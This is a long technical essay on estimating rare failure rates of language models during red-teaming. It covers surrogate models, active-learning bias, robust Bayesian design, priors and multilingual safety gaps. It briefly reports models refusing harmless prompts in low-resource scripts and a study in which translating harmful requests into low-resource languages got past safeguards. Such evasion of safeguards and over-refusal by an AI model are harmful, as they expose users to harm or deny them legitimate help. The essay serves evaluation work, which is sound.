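Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, measured this problem with a small story-writing model. They built two proposals to find highly toxic stories, and both estimated the rate of such stories to within 8%. They then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the samples. The true rate was now 2.9 in 10,000, but the estimates were 1.1 and 1.2 in 10,000, about 60% too low, because the proposals rarely produced the milder stories that now counted as failures. A red team that changes its definition of harm after testing would have the same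 problem.

Their own method samples only from the original model. It pauses a group of half-written answers at intervals, copies the ones that seem likely to end in failure, and drops some of the others. Each answer carries a weight, and the copies share the weight of the answers they replace, so the estimate is unbiased however badly the method predicts which answers will fail. After the change of threshold, the best versions were off by 1% to 2%. Poor predictions still waste samples, though. On another story prompt, the best version needed about half as many samples as direct sampling, while a version that relied only on the toxicity score of the unfinished story needed more than twice as many.

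*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to measure how much it helps to train a model to avoid a particular failure. In the main example, the failure is a coding mistake that can leak a password-like token. Running the old and new models 2,000 times each usually finds no failures in either, so the developer can't tell whether the training worked. The researchers shift the new model's output probabilities back towards the old model's, and then further in the same direction, until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there and extrapolate back along the same path. With up to about 1,000 labelled answers per estimate, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, for rates as low as about one in 100,000.

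They also compared extrapolation with reweighting the same samples. Reweighting was more accurate for short pieces of code, where the failure takes a single form. For longer functions, where the failure takes several forms, reweighting was sometimes far off, and extrapolation avoided the largest errors.

These techniques need access to the model's internal workings or its full output probabilities, so an outside red team usually can't use them on a commercial model. Most of them also estimate the failure probability of one prompt at a time. At 500 answers per prompt, 100,000 answers cover only 200 prompts, so an estimate of the overall failure rate still depends on whether those 200 include the kinds that cause failures.

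## What goes wrong when the surrogate model is wrong

An evaluator who uses a surrogate model relies on its predictions for prompts nobody sent. Those predictions depend on assumptions about how failures are spread across prompts. If an assumption is false, the predictions can be far off, and the evaluator can't tell from their stated uncertainty, because it is calculated from the same assumption.

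### Ways to misdescribe failures

Many surrogates assume that prompts with similar embeddings get similar scores. In the earlier example of two prompts with an assumed correlation of 0.8, suppose the first gets a harmless answer, scored 0. The surrogate's prediction for the second then falls from 0.10 ± 0.20 to 0.04 ± 0.14. If the second prompt is a rewording that actually scores 0.9, that is more than six standard deviations above the prediction. The evaluator would have considered such a score practically impossible, yet *Estimating Tail Risks* found that rewording can change the probability of failure enormously.

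Most Gaussian processes treat yes-or-no results as normally distributed, so they can predict failure rates below zero. They also usually assume that every result is equally noisy. But a yes-or-no result from a region with failure rate p has a variance of p(1−p), which is 0.0099 when p is 1% and 0.25 when p is 50%. With a single noise level for both regions, the evaluator will trust results from the 50% region too much or results from the 1% region too little.

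There is no easy fix for this. *ProEval* tried rounding each predicted score to 0 or 1 before averaging. With the score-based kernel, rounding cut the error on the Jigsaw comments from 1.6 percentage points to 0.1, but raised it on the law questions from 0.6 to 8.3.

An evaluator who takes the kernel from earlier models assumes that the new model fails on the same combinations of questions as they did. This can be false if the new model is much weaker or stronger than the earlier ones, or is a new version of one of them. Developers train new versions on the failures that testers found, so the old results go out of date fastest where they showed the most failures. After Samvelyan and colleagues trained a model on the failures they had found, the old kind of prompt almost never caused a failure, but a new search still found many. A surrogate fitted before that training would have directed the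 evaluator to the old kind of prompt.

### Growing confidence in a wrong answer

The damage is worse when the evaluator also uses the wrong surrogate to choose the probes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that requests differ in how indirect they are, from t = 0 to t = 1, and that use is spread evenly over this range. The model fails 1% of the time at both ends and 10% of the time in the middle:

p(t) = 0.01 + 0.36 t(1 − t)

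The overall failure rate is 7%. The evaluator has 300 probes and a surrogate that assumes the failure rate follows a straight line.

1. The quickest way to pin down a straight line is to measure its two ends. If the surrogate treats all results as equally noisy, the rule that maximizes expected information gain sends 150 probes to each end.
2. Each end produces one or two failures.
3. The evaluator draws a line through two points near 1%. Some straight line passes through any two points, so the fit looks perfect. The estimated overall rate is 1.0%, with a standard error of 0.6 points.
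4. Nothing in the results suggests that the middle needs testing, so the rule keeps choosing the ends. After 3,000 probes the estimate is still 1.0%, but the standard error has shrunk to 0.2 points. The true rate is now more than 30 standard errors away.

If the evaluator had instead drawn 300 probes at random from the use distribution, the best-fitting straight line would have been flat at about 7%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. That line would give the correct average even though it gives the wrong failure rate for most prompts. The large error in the estimated rate therefore comes from combining a wrong surrogate with unrepresentative probes.

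This effect is called active-learning bias. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied it in simulations much like this example. They generated data from quadratic curves and fitted them with a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic, in 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 measurements each. Choosing measurements by expected information gain reduced prediction error faster than choosing at random when the fitted model was a quadratic or a cubic, which can both match the true curve. When the model was a straight line, choosing by expected information gain ended with a larger error than choosing at random. The bias was larger when the straight line fitted the true curve less well.

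The bias in these simulations came from measuring an unrepresentative part of the range. Feedback from the results can't have caused it, because in a linear model with constant noise the best measurements don't depend on the results and can all be chosen in advance. *ProEval*'s estimation rule also picks questions without using the scores, so its estimates could be biased in the same way.

Sloman and colleagues also found the bias in a test with feedback, where simulated people decided whether to accept each of 200 gambles and a program used their choices so far to pick the next one. The program assumed that people weigh payoffs by their true probabilities, but the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, a more realistic account of how people treat risk. Choosing gambles by expected information gain again led to worse predictions than choosing them at random.

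A schedule fixed by the prior can't recover from a bad prior. Revising the schedule as verdicts arrive helps only if the early answers are informative, and when failures are rare they often aren't, even with a sound surrogate. Judging by Broadwater and Broadwater's tests of Qwen 2.5 7B, a scheduler that dropped every prompt after five safe answers would miss about half of the prompts that fail at least once in 150 tries.

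### Choosing probes that offset the error

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, looked for a rule that would choose better measurements when the model is wrong. They start by splitting the prediction error into parts. In red-teaming terms, let f* be a prompt's true score, f̄ the prediction of the best surrogate that the evaluator's assumptions allow, and f̂ the prediction of the surrogate fitted to the actual probes. Averaged over the use distribution,

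mean of (f̂ − f*)² = mean of (f̄ − f*)² + mean of (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × mean of (f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

The first term on the right measures how wrong the assumptions are, and no choice of probes can reduce it. The second measures how far the fitted surrogate is from the best one. The last term depends on whether these two errors add up or cancel. Suppose a prompt's true score is 0.50 and the best surrogate predicts 0.40. Fitted predictions of 0.35 and 0.45 are equally far from 0.40, but the first misses the truth by 0.15 and the second by 0.05. Tang and colleagues call a measurement "de-amplifying" if it makes the errors tend to cancel.

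Their rule multiplies the expected information gain by two factors. One is larger for measurements that make the full dataset more representative of the target distribution. The other is larger where the fitted model disagrees with a second model, which stands in for the unknown f̄.

The rule had the lowest prediction error in three simulated problems where the model was wrong: fitting a line to a quadratic curve, locating the sources of a signal, and tracking a drug in the blood. Random choice and plain expected information gain both did worse. In the signal and drug problems, the rule also chose the least representative measurements of any method. This suggests that unrepresentative measurements can be useful if their errors happen to offset the model's.

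However, the rule did badly when Barlas and colleagues later tested it on a drug problem in which the model was wrong in other ways, with corrupted measurements or a wrong description of the noise. Its error was so much larger than that of the other methods that the paper's main graph leaves it out. Sloman and Kaski worked on both papers, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the poor result. The rule also has settings that nobody yet knows how to choose in a principled way. A red team that wants to use it should first try it on simulated failure rates that break the surrogate's assumptions in several ways.

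### Old results from unlike models

*ProEval* tries to avoid misleading results from earlier models by building the kernel only from models similar to the one being tested. It summarizes each model's results on other benchmarks in a few numbers and groups models with similar results. If the tested model's group contains fewer than three models, the method gives no estimate.

In tests that paired each of four target models with one source model at a time, an unsuitable source raised the error in the predicted failure rate by up to a hundredfold. Errors exceeded 10 percentage points with Gemma 3 12B as the source, and 7 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo or Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted each other's failure rates to within one point.

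The hundredfold increase is so large partly because the best pairs had tiny errors. But an error of 10 points is still worse than the average error of random sampling, which was 6.7 points over the nine datasets. Gemini 3 Pro was a poor source even though Google made both it and two of the four targets, so a shared developer evidently doesn't guarantee that two models fail on the same questions.

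The sorting step needs the tested model's results on other benchmarks. A brand-new model has none, so *ProEval* uses all earlier models without sorting them. The abstention rule therefore can't protect the first tests of a new model, when an evaluator knows least about whether it resembles the earlier ones.

When the kernel comes from the wording of the questions, the results look a lot like active-learning bias. With unadjusted embeddings and questions chosen by *ProEval*'s rule, the error for Gemini 2.5 Flash was larger than with random sampling on seven of the nine datasets. The table gives the average error over all nine datasets, in percentage points, for questions picked at random and by the rule. Random sampling without a surrogate had an average error of 6.7 points.

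| Source of the kernel | Questions picked at random | Questions picked by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' scores | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Adjusted embeddings | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Unadjusted embeddings | 9.2 | 10.6 |

The rule nearly halved the error with a good kernel but increased it with the two weaker ones. This is consistent with the rule choosing questions that were informative only according to a wrong surrogate.

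The evidence for this interpretation is suggestive but thin. For adjusted embeddings, the increase comes from a single dataset, DICES, where the error rose from 7.8 to 25.3 points. For unadjusted embeddings, the rule did worse than random picks on five datasets and better on four. The number of datasets on which unadjusted embeddings did worse than random sampling also fell from seven to three in a variant that started from an expected failure rate of 50% for every question, instead of taking the expectation from other models.

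### A tested model stronger than its predecessors

Developers usually test models that are more capable than any in their records. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) measured how well prediction methods work in this situation. The paper used seven benchmarks with results from several hundred language models. It fitted each method to results from 30 of those models, then used the method to predict other models' full scores from their results on 10% of the questions.

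Their own method picks questions that are closely related to the overall score but don't duplicate each other, then predicts the score by regression. They also tested AIPW, which takes a random sample and uses the earlier models' results only to adjust its average. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared) in percentage points. In the first column, the 30 earlier models covered the whole range of ability. In the others, they came from the weaker half or the weaker 70% of models, and the tested models came from the strongest 30%.

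| Method | Tested models like the earlier ones | Learned from the weakest 50% | Learned from the weakest 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected questions with regression | 1.9 | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 11.7 | 10.1 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 2.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Plain random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Random sample with correction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

The best method in familiar conditions became one of the worst when the tested models were stronger. The plain random sample performed about as well as before and beat every method except the corrected random sample, which did better by too small a margin to be conclusive. The regression method put about 8% of pairs of models in the wrong order when the tested models were like the earlier ones, and 24% when it had learned from the weaker half of the models. The random sample got about 12% wrong in both cases.

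A likely reason is that the regression method favours questions of medium difficulty, because these best separate the models it has already seen. A much stronger model may answer all of them correctly, and its answers then give the method little information. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the method's predictions are too low for the best models and too high for the worst.

Testing a model from a new developer matters much less than testing one with a new level of ability. Bowyer and colleagues left out one family of models at a time, such as Meta's Llama models, and tested on that family. The regression method's error stayed at 1.9 points. Ling and colleagues report a related result for BestRand, which uses a few cheap models to choose among random subsets of a benchmark. It did significantly worse when those models all had low scores than when their scores spanned the whole range.

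These benchmarks measure correct answers rather than harmful ones, and a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. But the problem could be just as serious in red teaming if each new model refuses most of the requests that older ones answered. The prompts that best separated the old models would then all get safe answers, and the few remaining failures would be on prompts that testers would have had no reason to choose from the old results.

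### Giving each result less weight

One way to guard against a wrong model is to trust it less. Sloman and colleagues repeated their straight-line simulations with an assumed noise standard deviation ten times as large, and the active-learning bias disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the original measurements and changed only the assumed noise. The improvement therefore came from wider, less confident predictions, which were less wrong, rather than from better measurements.

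This protection makes the estimate much less precise. In the example with 300 probes at the two ends, the same change would raise the standard error from 0.6 to 5.7 points. The true rate of 7% would then be about one standard error from the estimate of 1%, but the 300 probes would provide only as much information as three.

Generalized Bayesian design, which Barlas and colleagues developed, offers finer control. It replaces the usual formula for updating beliefs with one that can give suspicious results less weight, and it uses the same weights when choosing the next measurement. In its simplest form, with a Beta prior and k failures in n probes, the posterior is

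Beta(a + ωk, b + ω(n − k))

where ω is the weight of each result. With a flat prior, 3 failures in 20 probes and ω = 0.5, the estimate is 21% ± 11 points, compared with 18% ± 8 when each result has full weight.

In the drug problem, where half of the measurements could be corrupted, generalized design often predicted best when it used a more elaborate formula that discounts outliers. When the model was right, this method did worse than ordinary design because it learned more slowly. It also takes a lot of computing. The researchers chose a different ω for each problem, from 0.2 to 1, partly according to how much corruption they expected, which a red team wouldn't know in advance.

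The outlier formula also depends on how the probability of a result changes when the result changes slightly. A yes-or-no verdict can't change slightly, so a red team would have to use the simple form above. That form reduces the weight of all verdicts equally, including correct ones. In the corrupted drug problem, with ω = 0.2, its predictions got worse as more data came in.

Maximin design starts from the worst case. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, imagine an opponent who may distort the evaluator's model by a limited amount to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The evaluator picks the design that does best against this opponent. When the limit is small, the value of a design is approximately

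expected information gain − [(1 − α)/2] × (variance of the information gained)

where α is 1 for full trust in the model and falls as trust falls. The rule therefore prefers a dependable gain to a larger but uncertain one. The matching update is the Beta formula above, with α in place of ω.

One of their simulations resembles the estimation of failure rates. An experimenter divides 100 trials between two groups to estimate the success rate in each, assuming that the trials are independent. In fact, results within a group are correlated, as they would be for near-duplicate prompts. With full trust in the model, the rule split the trials 41 to 59, and the estimated rates had a typical error of 10.6 percentage points. The stated intervals were also much too narrow. Reducing trust in the model by setting α to 0.147 lowered the error to 7.1 points, but reducing it further, to α = 0.011, raised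 the error to 12.0 points, which was worse than with full trust.

The best result came from a design that gave all 100 trials to one group and none to the other. It worked because the simulation drew the true rates from the experimenter's prior, so the prior was a good guide to the untested group. A red team with a poor prior would take a serious risk by leaving a region without probes.

Most of the improvement came from the discounted update. With the same α, the criterion of Barlas and colleagues split the trials 39 to 61, and the error was 7.6 points. An evaluator could therefore get most of the benefit by discounting the results and keeping a more even split.

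### Random probes as a safeguard

Discounting makes the evaluator less confident in a wrong answer, but it doesn't send any probes to the middle of the range, where the surrogate in the straight-line example is wrong. Random probes do reach the middle, and Sloman and colleagues recommend adding exploratory trials for this reason, but the benefit depends on how the evaluator uses them. The table compares four ways to use the 300 probes in that example, where the true failure rate is 7%.

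| Use of 300 probes | Average estimate | Stated standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All at the two ends, with a line fitted to them | 1.0% | 0.6 points |
| 240 at the ends and 60 at random, with one line fitted to all | 2.2% | 0.8 points |
| 240 at the ends, with 60 at random to correct the line | 7.0% | 3.3 points |
| All at random | 7.0% | 1.5 points |

Adding random probes and fitting the same wrong surrogate barely helps, because the 240 probes at the ends outweigh the 60 random ones. The evaluator could fit a more flexible surrogate, or weight each result by its chance of selection, though weighting can bring back the unstable weights of uneven sampling. The evaluator could also leave the random probes out of the fit and use them to check it.

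Suppose the evaluator holds out the 60 random probes and checks whether they produce more failures than the surrogate predicts. If the true rate were 1%, as the line implies, three or more failures would occur only 2% of the time. At the true rate of 7%, they occur 80% of the time, so the check will probably expose the error. The held-out probes have to be random draws from the use distribution, because probes chosen by the surrogate's own rule would all come from the two ends and the check would miss the error.

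A check this small can catch only large errors. If the true rate were 2%, twice the surrogate's estimate, 60 random probes would produce three or more failures 12% of the time. Passing this check therefore doesn't show the surrogate is accurate. The check also can't detect a faulty judge, because the judge makes the same mistakes on the held-out answers.

The evaluator can also use the random probes to correct the estimate. The correction that did best in Bowyer and colleagues' tests on stronger models works much like the adjustment in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*. If the evaluator draws n questions at random from a pool of N,

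estimate = sample failure rate + [(N − n)/N] × (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the sample)

Suppose a model fails 12% of 100 questions drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. The surrogate predicts a failure rate of 10% for the sampled questions and 8% for the rest, which suggests that the sample was harder than average. The estimate is then 12% + 0.9 × (8% − 10%), or 10.2%. If the surrogate is useless and predicts the same rate for every question, the correction is zero and the estimate is the plain sample rate. This explains why the method worked when the other uses of old results failed.

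When the surrogate is good, the corrected sample is less precise than the regression method. For tested models that resembled the earlier ones, its error was 3.0 points, compared with 1.9 for regression. The loss of precision is greatest when only a small part of the budget is random. In the straight-line example, the 60 random probes removed the bias, but the standard error of 3.3 points was more than twice what it would have been if the evaluator had drawn all 300 probes at random.

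## Who bears the cost of a poor prior

Held-out random probes can expose a surrogate that gets the overall failure rate badly wrong, but they rarely reveal that a prior is wrong about one small region, because few probes land there and the estimated overall rate stays almost right.

Suppose that one language accounts for 1% of a chatbot's use, and the model fails 20% of the time in it. The evaluator's prior for the failure rate in this language is Beta(1,999), which has a mean of 0.1%. A careful evaluator could arrive at this prior by starting from a flat prior, seeing 998 safe answers in a row in English, and assuming that the model behaves the same way in other languages.

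With this prior, the language gets very few probes. One probe there would reduce the variance of the overall rate R by an expected 1.0 × 10⁻¹³. The first probe in region A of the three-region chatbot had an expected reduction of 8.7 × 10⁻⁷, and A would keep the higher score until it had received nearly 300,000 probes. Neyman allocation based on the same belief would give the language about 3 probes in 1,000, while the true rates would justify 39 if the rest of use fails 1% of the time.

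Suppose the evaluator sends five probes anyway and one fails. The posterior is Beta(2,1003), with a mean of 0.2%, about a hundredfold too low. The error in R is only

0.01 × (20% − 0.2%) = 0.2 percentage points

A simple random sample of 1,000 probes would have a standard error of 0.34 points here, so nobody would notice the difference. But of a million answers, 10,000 will be in this language and 2,000 of those will fail, while the estimate predicts 20.

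There is also a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of the five probes fails. More probes correct the estimate slowly, because the prior has as much weight as a thousand probes. After 990 probes with 198 failures, the estimate would be only 10%.

With a flat prior, one failure in five gives an estimate of 29%, which is much closer. But a flat prior overestimates the failure rate when a region is safe. If the true rate is 0.1%, all five answers will almost certainly be safe, and the estimate will be 14%, about 140 times the true rate. It takes 98 safe answers in a row to bring the estimate down to 1%. An evaluator with a hundred such regions would need nearly 10,000 probes to bring every estimate down that far.

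### Who pays for which mistake

When an evaluator wrongly calls a region safe, the people who use the model there are harmed first. They get harmful answers that they had no reason to expect from the published overall failure rate. The developer can launch on time but may have to deal with incidents and repairs later. An outside evaluator who endorsed the figure loses credibility, and a regulator who relied on it has allowed a harm that was missing from the report.

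A false alarm immediately costs the developer money through more testing, extra filters or a delayed launch. The outside evaluator has wasted probes and lost some of the developer's trust, and a regulator may hold back a useful product. A false alarm can also harm users in the region, if the developer makes the model refuse more of their harmless requests or doesn't offer it in their language. Both mistakes can therefore harm users, while the developer's immediate costs come mainly from false alarms.

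The developer usually knows the most about the model and often sets the prior. An optimistic prior helps the developer by lowering the estimated failure rate and by directing probes away from the region where they could contradict that estimate. A developer who wants to fix the model has good reason to be accurate, but that reason is weaker when the figure is meant to persuade outsiders. Other evaluators have incentives too. A contractor may want to be hired again, and an independent tester may get more attention for finding failures.

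No published study seems to have measured whether AI developers choose optimistic priors. The nearest evidence comes from drug trials, where companies can use earlier results as a prior. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes comments on draft US guidance about such priors. Two industry groups warned that the demands for justification and documentation could discourage companies from using Bayesian methods. The American Academy of Pediatrics asked for more care in carrying adult results over to children and said drug developers shouldn't treat children as a uniform group.

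Each side asked for what you would expect given its position, though this doesn't show that any company set a prior dishonestly. The industry's complaint has some merit. One of the groups pointed out that heavy paperwork could deter companies from using noninformative priors, which contain the fewest assumptions to defend.

### Languages that testing neglects

Languages other than English are the clearest real example of neglected regions. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) calls multilingual safety severely underexplored relative to its practical importance. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%.

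Newer measurements show smaller gaps. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, an older open model, answered the same 75 requests in six languages. It gave no unsafe answers in English but 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other five, with rates from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. An evaluator who started from a flat prior and carried the English result over would have expected 1.3% in those languages. But the counts are small, and a program did both the translating and the labelling. No Yoruba speaker checked the six unsafe labels behind a rate of 24% on one subset.

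*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found, based on human annotation, that safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that the gap varied with the type of harm. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared models' safety scores on English prompts alone with their scores on a sample in four languages, including English. Among the 12 models below the maximum score, the average drop was 0.03. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. A quarter of the four-language sample was in English, so the model must have scored about 0.49 on the other three languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both.

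A model can also be more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found 22 such model configurations, although *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, describes a consistent pattern of weaker safety in languages with fewer resources. An evaluator who always expected models to be less safe in low-resource languages would have misjudged all 22 configurations.

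*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports both kinds of mistake in models tested in 12 South Asian languages, which are spoken by over 1.2 billion people. The share of safe answers varied by more than 17% between languages. Some models refused harmless prompts in low-resource scripts, while others failed to flag unsafe content.

The judge may be weak in the same languages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, the newest moderation models cover as many as 119 languages, but much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated from English. If a judge missed half the failures in the worked example, the chance of recording none in five probes would rise from 33% to 59%.

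Careful modelling can produce a better prior than a blanket assumption. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* fits a statistical model that separates a language model's general robustness from the difficulty of the prompt and of the language. For a language left out of the fitting, the statistical model assigned a failure a higher risk than a safe answer 87.5% of the time.

### Penalizing underestimates more

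Most of the allocation rules in earlier sections minimize variance, which treats an error of 0.2 points the same way in either direction. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that can penalize underestimates more. If the true rate is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

L(q, p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from t = q to t = p

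The integral adds up the distance from the truth at each value between the truth and the estimate. A larger α gives more weight to values near zero, which the integral covers when the estimate is too low. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The table omits ε and compares a hundredfold underestimate with a hundredfold overestimate of the same rate.

| α | Penalty for the underestimate, relative to the overestimate | Suggested use |
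|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 1/10,000 | none |
| 1.5 | equal | neutral comparison of methods |
| 2 | 26 times | product safety oversight (1.7 to 2.2) |
| 3 | 10,000 times | catastrophic-risk audit (3 to 6) |

With α = 2, the penalty is about 95 for an estimate of 0.2% in the language where the model fails 20% of the time, and about 4 for the flat prior's estimate of 14% in a region where the true rate is 0.1%.

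The choice of α can decide which method looks best. Parulekar and Liu compared ways of estimating very rare outputs of small language models. With α = 1.5, their method beat the strongest existing method on two models and tied with it on the third. With α = 2, the existing method won because it tends to overestimate. The models had only one to four layers, so these results may not hold for large ones.

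The score can't correct a poor prior. It is a proper scoring rule, so whatever α is, evaluators minimize their expected penalty by reporting the mean of what they believe. An evaluator who sincerely holds the Beta(1,999) prior will still report 0.2% and will be penalized only when somebody learns the true rate. A developer that measures failure rates in production traffic, as OpenAI has done, could score its regional forecasts after release. This would discourage optimism in later forecasts but wouldn't protect the first users.

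The evaluator could also choose probes by their expected effect on this penalty. If uncertainty is measured by variance, a probe in a region with a flat prior reduces uncertainty about that region's failure rate 28 million times as much as a probe in the falsely safe language reduces uncertainty about that language's rate. With α = 2, the ratio falls to about 190, but the language still ranks last.

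### Reporting a range instead of one prior

An evaluator who can't defend any single prior can use several and report the range of results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply this idea, called imprecise probability, to language models. They illustrate it with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. A single Beta(2,2) prior gives an estimate of 0.36 for the probability of heads. If each parameter may lie anywhere from 1 to 3, the estimate ranges from 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper gives 0.31 to 0.38, which leaves out the most extreme combinations.)

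An assessor can also use the method to turn a vague opinion into such ranges. For example, they might believe that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, with as much confidence as 30 to 100 observations would give. The method converts both intervals into ranges for the prior's parameters, then uses those to calculate a range for the overall figure.

For the neglected language, an evaluator could use every prior from Beta(1,999) to Beta(1,1). After one failure in five probes, the estimates would range from 0.2% to 29%. No one could mistake such a wide range for a finding of safety, and it shows that the language needs more probes. But the range depends on which priors the evaluator includes. If they included only priors from Beta(1,999) to Beta(1,499), they would report 0.2% to 0.4%, which looks precise but is still far too low.

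A range also reflects only the uncertainties that the evaluator included. In one simulation, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues varied the priors but fixed the shares of use at the wrong values. The central estimates ranged from 57.1% to 57.5%, while the true success rate was 58.6%.

Their method also pools results within a domain, so the estimate for a region with few tests also uses results from the domain's other regions. This makes estimates more stable when the regions are alike. But if an evaluator put all languages in one domain, thousands of safe English answers could lower the estimated failure rate for a language with five probes, much as the Beta(1,999) prior did.

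### What drug regulators ask of a prior

Drug regulators face a similar problem when a company uses results from adults as a prior for a trial in children. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2026, the US regulator, the FDA, warns that adult results given full weight would often overwhelm the children's results, whatever those were. It therefore recommends discounting the adult results, and describes two methods that also suit the neglected language.

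The simpler method gives each old result a fixed fraction of the weight of a new one. The other mixes two priors, one based on the old results and one that assumes very little, and the new results shift the weight between them. The table shows both methods applied to the five probes. The mixture starts with 95% of its weight on Beta(1,999) and 5% on the flat prior.

| Prior for the language | Estimate after one failure in five | Estimate after none in five |
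|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,999) | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| English answers at 1/100 of full weight | 12% | 6% |
| Mixture | 18% | 0.2% |
| Flat | 29% | 14% |

The mixture responds so strongly because Beta(1,999) gives only a 0.5% chance of any failure in five probes, so when one occurs, most of the weight moves to the flat prior. The mixture also makes testing more attractive, because it raises the first probe's expected effect on the variance of R to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, slightly more than region A offered. If all five answers are safe, though, the mixture leaves the evaluator almost as falsely confident as before.

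The FDA also discusses sceptical priors, which make it harder to conclude that a drug has a large benefit. A red team would need to be sceptical of safety, and so expect more failures than the old results suggest. This helps protect the region's users from a model wrongly judged safe, but it makes false alarms more likely, so a sceptical prior should be backed by evidence as specific as an optimistic one requires.

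The draft says companies should fix and justify the prior in advance and show that they didn't select only the favourable earlier studies. In some cases, it suggests deciding how to borrow from earlier trials before seeing their results. A developer could likewise decide which old tests will count before seeing their results. This prevents anyone from adjusting the prior to suit the outcome, but a developer could still write down an optimistic prior, such as Beta(1,999), months ahead and follow the plan perfectly.

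Readers can detect that kind of optimism if the evaluator publishes how much the prior contributes. The FDA recommends stating the prior's effective sample size, which is the number of observations it counts as. In the worked example, the prior counts as 1,000 probes and the evaluator ran only five, so 99.5% of the information comes from the prior.

The FDA also asks for results under other reasonable priors. Llewellyn and colleagues ran this kind of check on their clustered benchmarks, and only strongly informative priors changed the results much. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists a related check, the tipping-point analysis, which finds how strong a prior has to be to produce the desired conclusion. After one failure in five probes, an estimated failure rate below 1% requires a Beta(1,b) prior worth more than 195 probes.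 A reader needs no further statistics to judge whether the developer has that much relevant evidence.

### Guaranteeing every region some probes

Disclosure adds no results from a region that got few or no probes, but an evaluator can guarantee some by setting a floor, a minimum number of probes per region that doesn't depend on the prior. The floor needed depends on the lowest failure rate the evaluator is unwilling to miss. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, a region needs 14 probes if the rate is 20%, 59 if it is 5%, and 299 if it is 1%. Sending 59 probes to each of the 112 combinations of policy area and language in Anthropic's tests would take 6,608 prompts, about as many as each outside contractor sent to Claude Fable 5.1.

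A floor doesn't help much if the prior still dominates the estimate. With the Beta(1,999) prior, 12 failures in 59 probes would give an estimate of 1.2%. The evaluator should therefore also report each region's raw counts, here 12 out of 59.

Another option is to minimize the largest standard error of any region by allocating probes in proportion to p_h(1 − p_h), regardless of the shares of use. The table compares several ways to split 1,000 probes among the chatbot's three regions, which have true failure rates of 1%, 10% and 50%.

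| Split | Probes in A, B and C | Largest regional standard error | Standard error of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 859, 136, 5 | 22 points | 0.35 points |
| Neyman with 100 reserved for C | 777, 123, 100 | 5 points | 0.36 points |
| Equal | 333 each | 2.7 points | 0.52 points |
| Smallest worst error | 28, 257, 715 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Reserving probes for C barely increases the standard error of R, but minimizing the worst error leaves only 28 probes for the region with 95% of the traffic and makes the standard error of R five times as large as under Neyman allocation. Minimizing the worst error also requires knowing the rates, and an evaluator who plans with a rate of 0.1% for the neglected language would again give it too few probes. Without any knowledge of the rates, the only way to guard against this is to plan for a rate of 50%, the most variable case, in every region, which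 splits the probes equally.

A Bayesian can reply that splitting probes equally across regions also assumes a prior. An equal split is the best plan only for someone who considers all regions equally uncertain and equally important, and it depends on who draws the regions. It also sends probes to harmless regions, which leaves fewer to protect the users of dangerous ones.

The reply is right about the harm a poor prior does, and that harm can be large. Suppose there are 100 regions and 1,000 probes. The prior correctly identifies ten regions that each fail 5% of the time, but it misses another that fails 20% of the time. The other 89 are safe.

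| Plan | Chance of finding a failure in a given suspected region | Chance of finding one in the missed region |
|---|---|---|
| 10 probes in every region | 40% | 89% |
| 100 in each suspected region, none elsewhere | 99% | 0% |
| 5 in every region, plus 50 more in each suspected one | 94% | 67% |

The third plan lowers the chance of finding a failure by five percentage points in the suspected regions and raises it by 67 in the missed one, so a modest floor is worthwhile here even for an evaluator who mostly trusts the prior. Users of the missed region still face a one-in-three chance that the testers see nothing wrong. Doubling the floor to 10 would reduce that to about one in nine, but it would use the whole budget, leaving nothing extra for the ten regions the evaluator rightly suspected.
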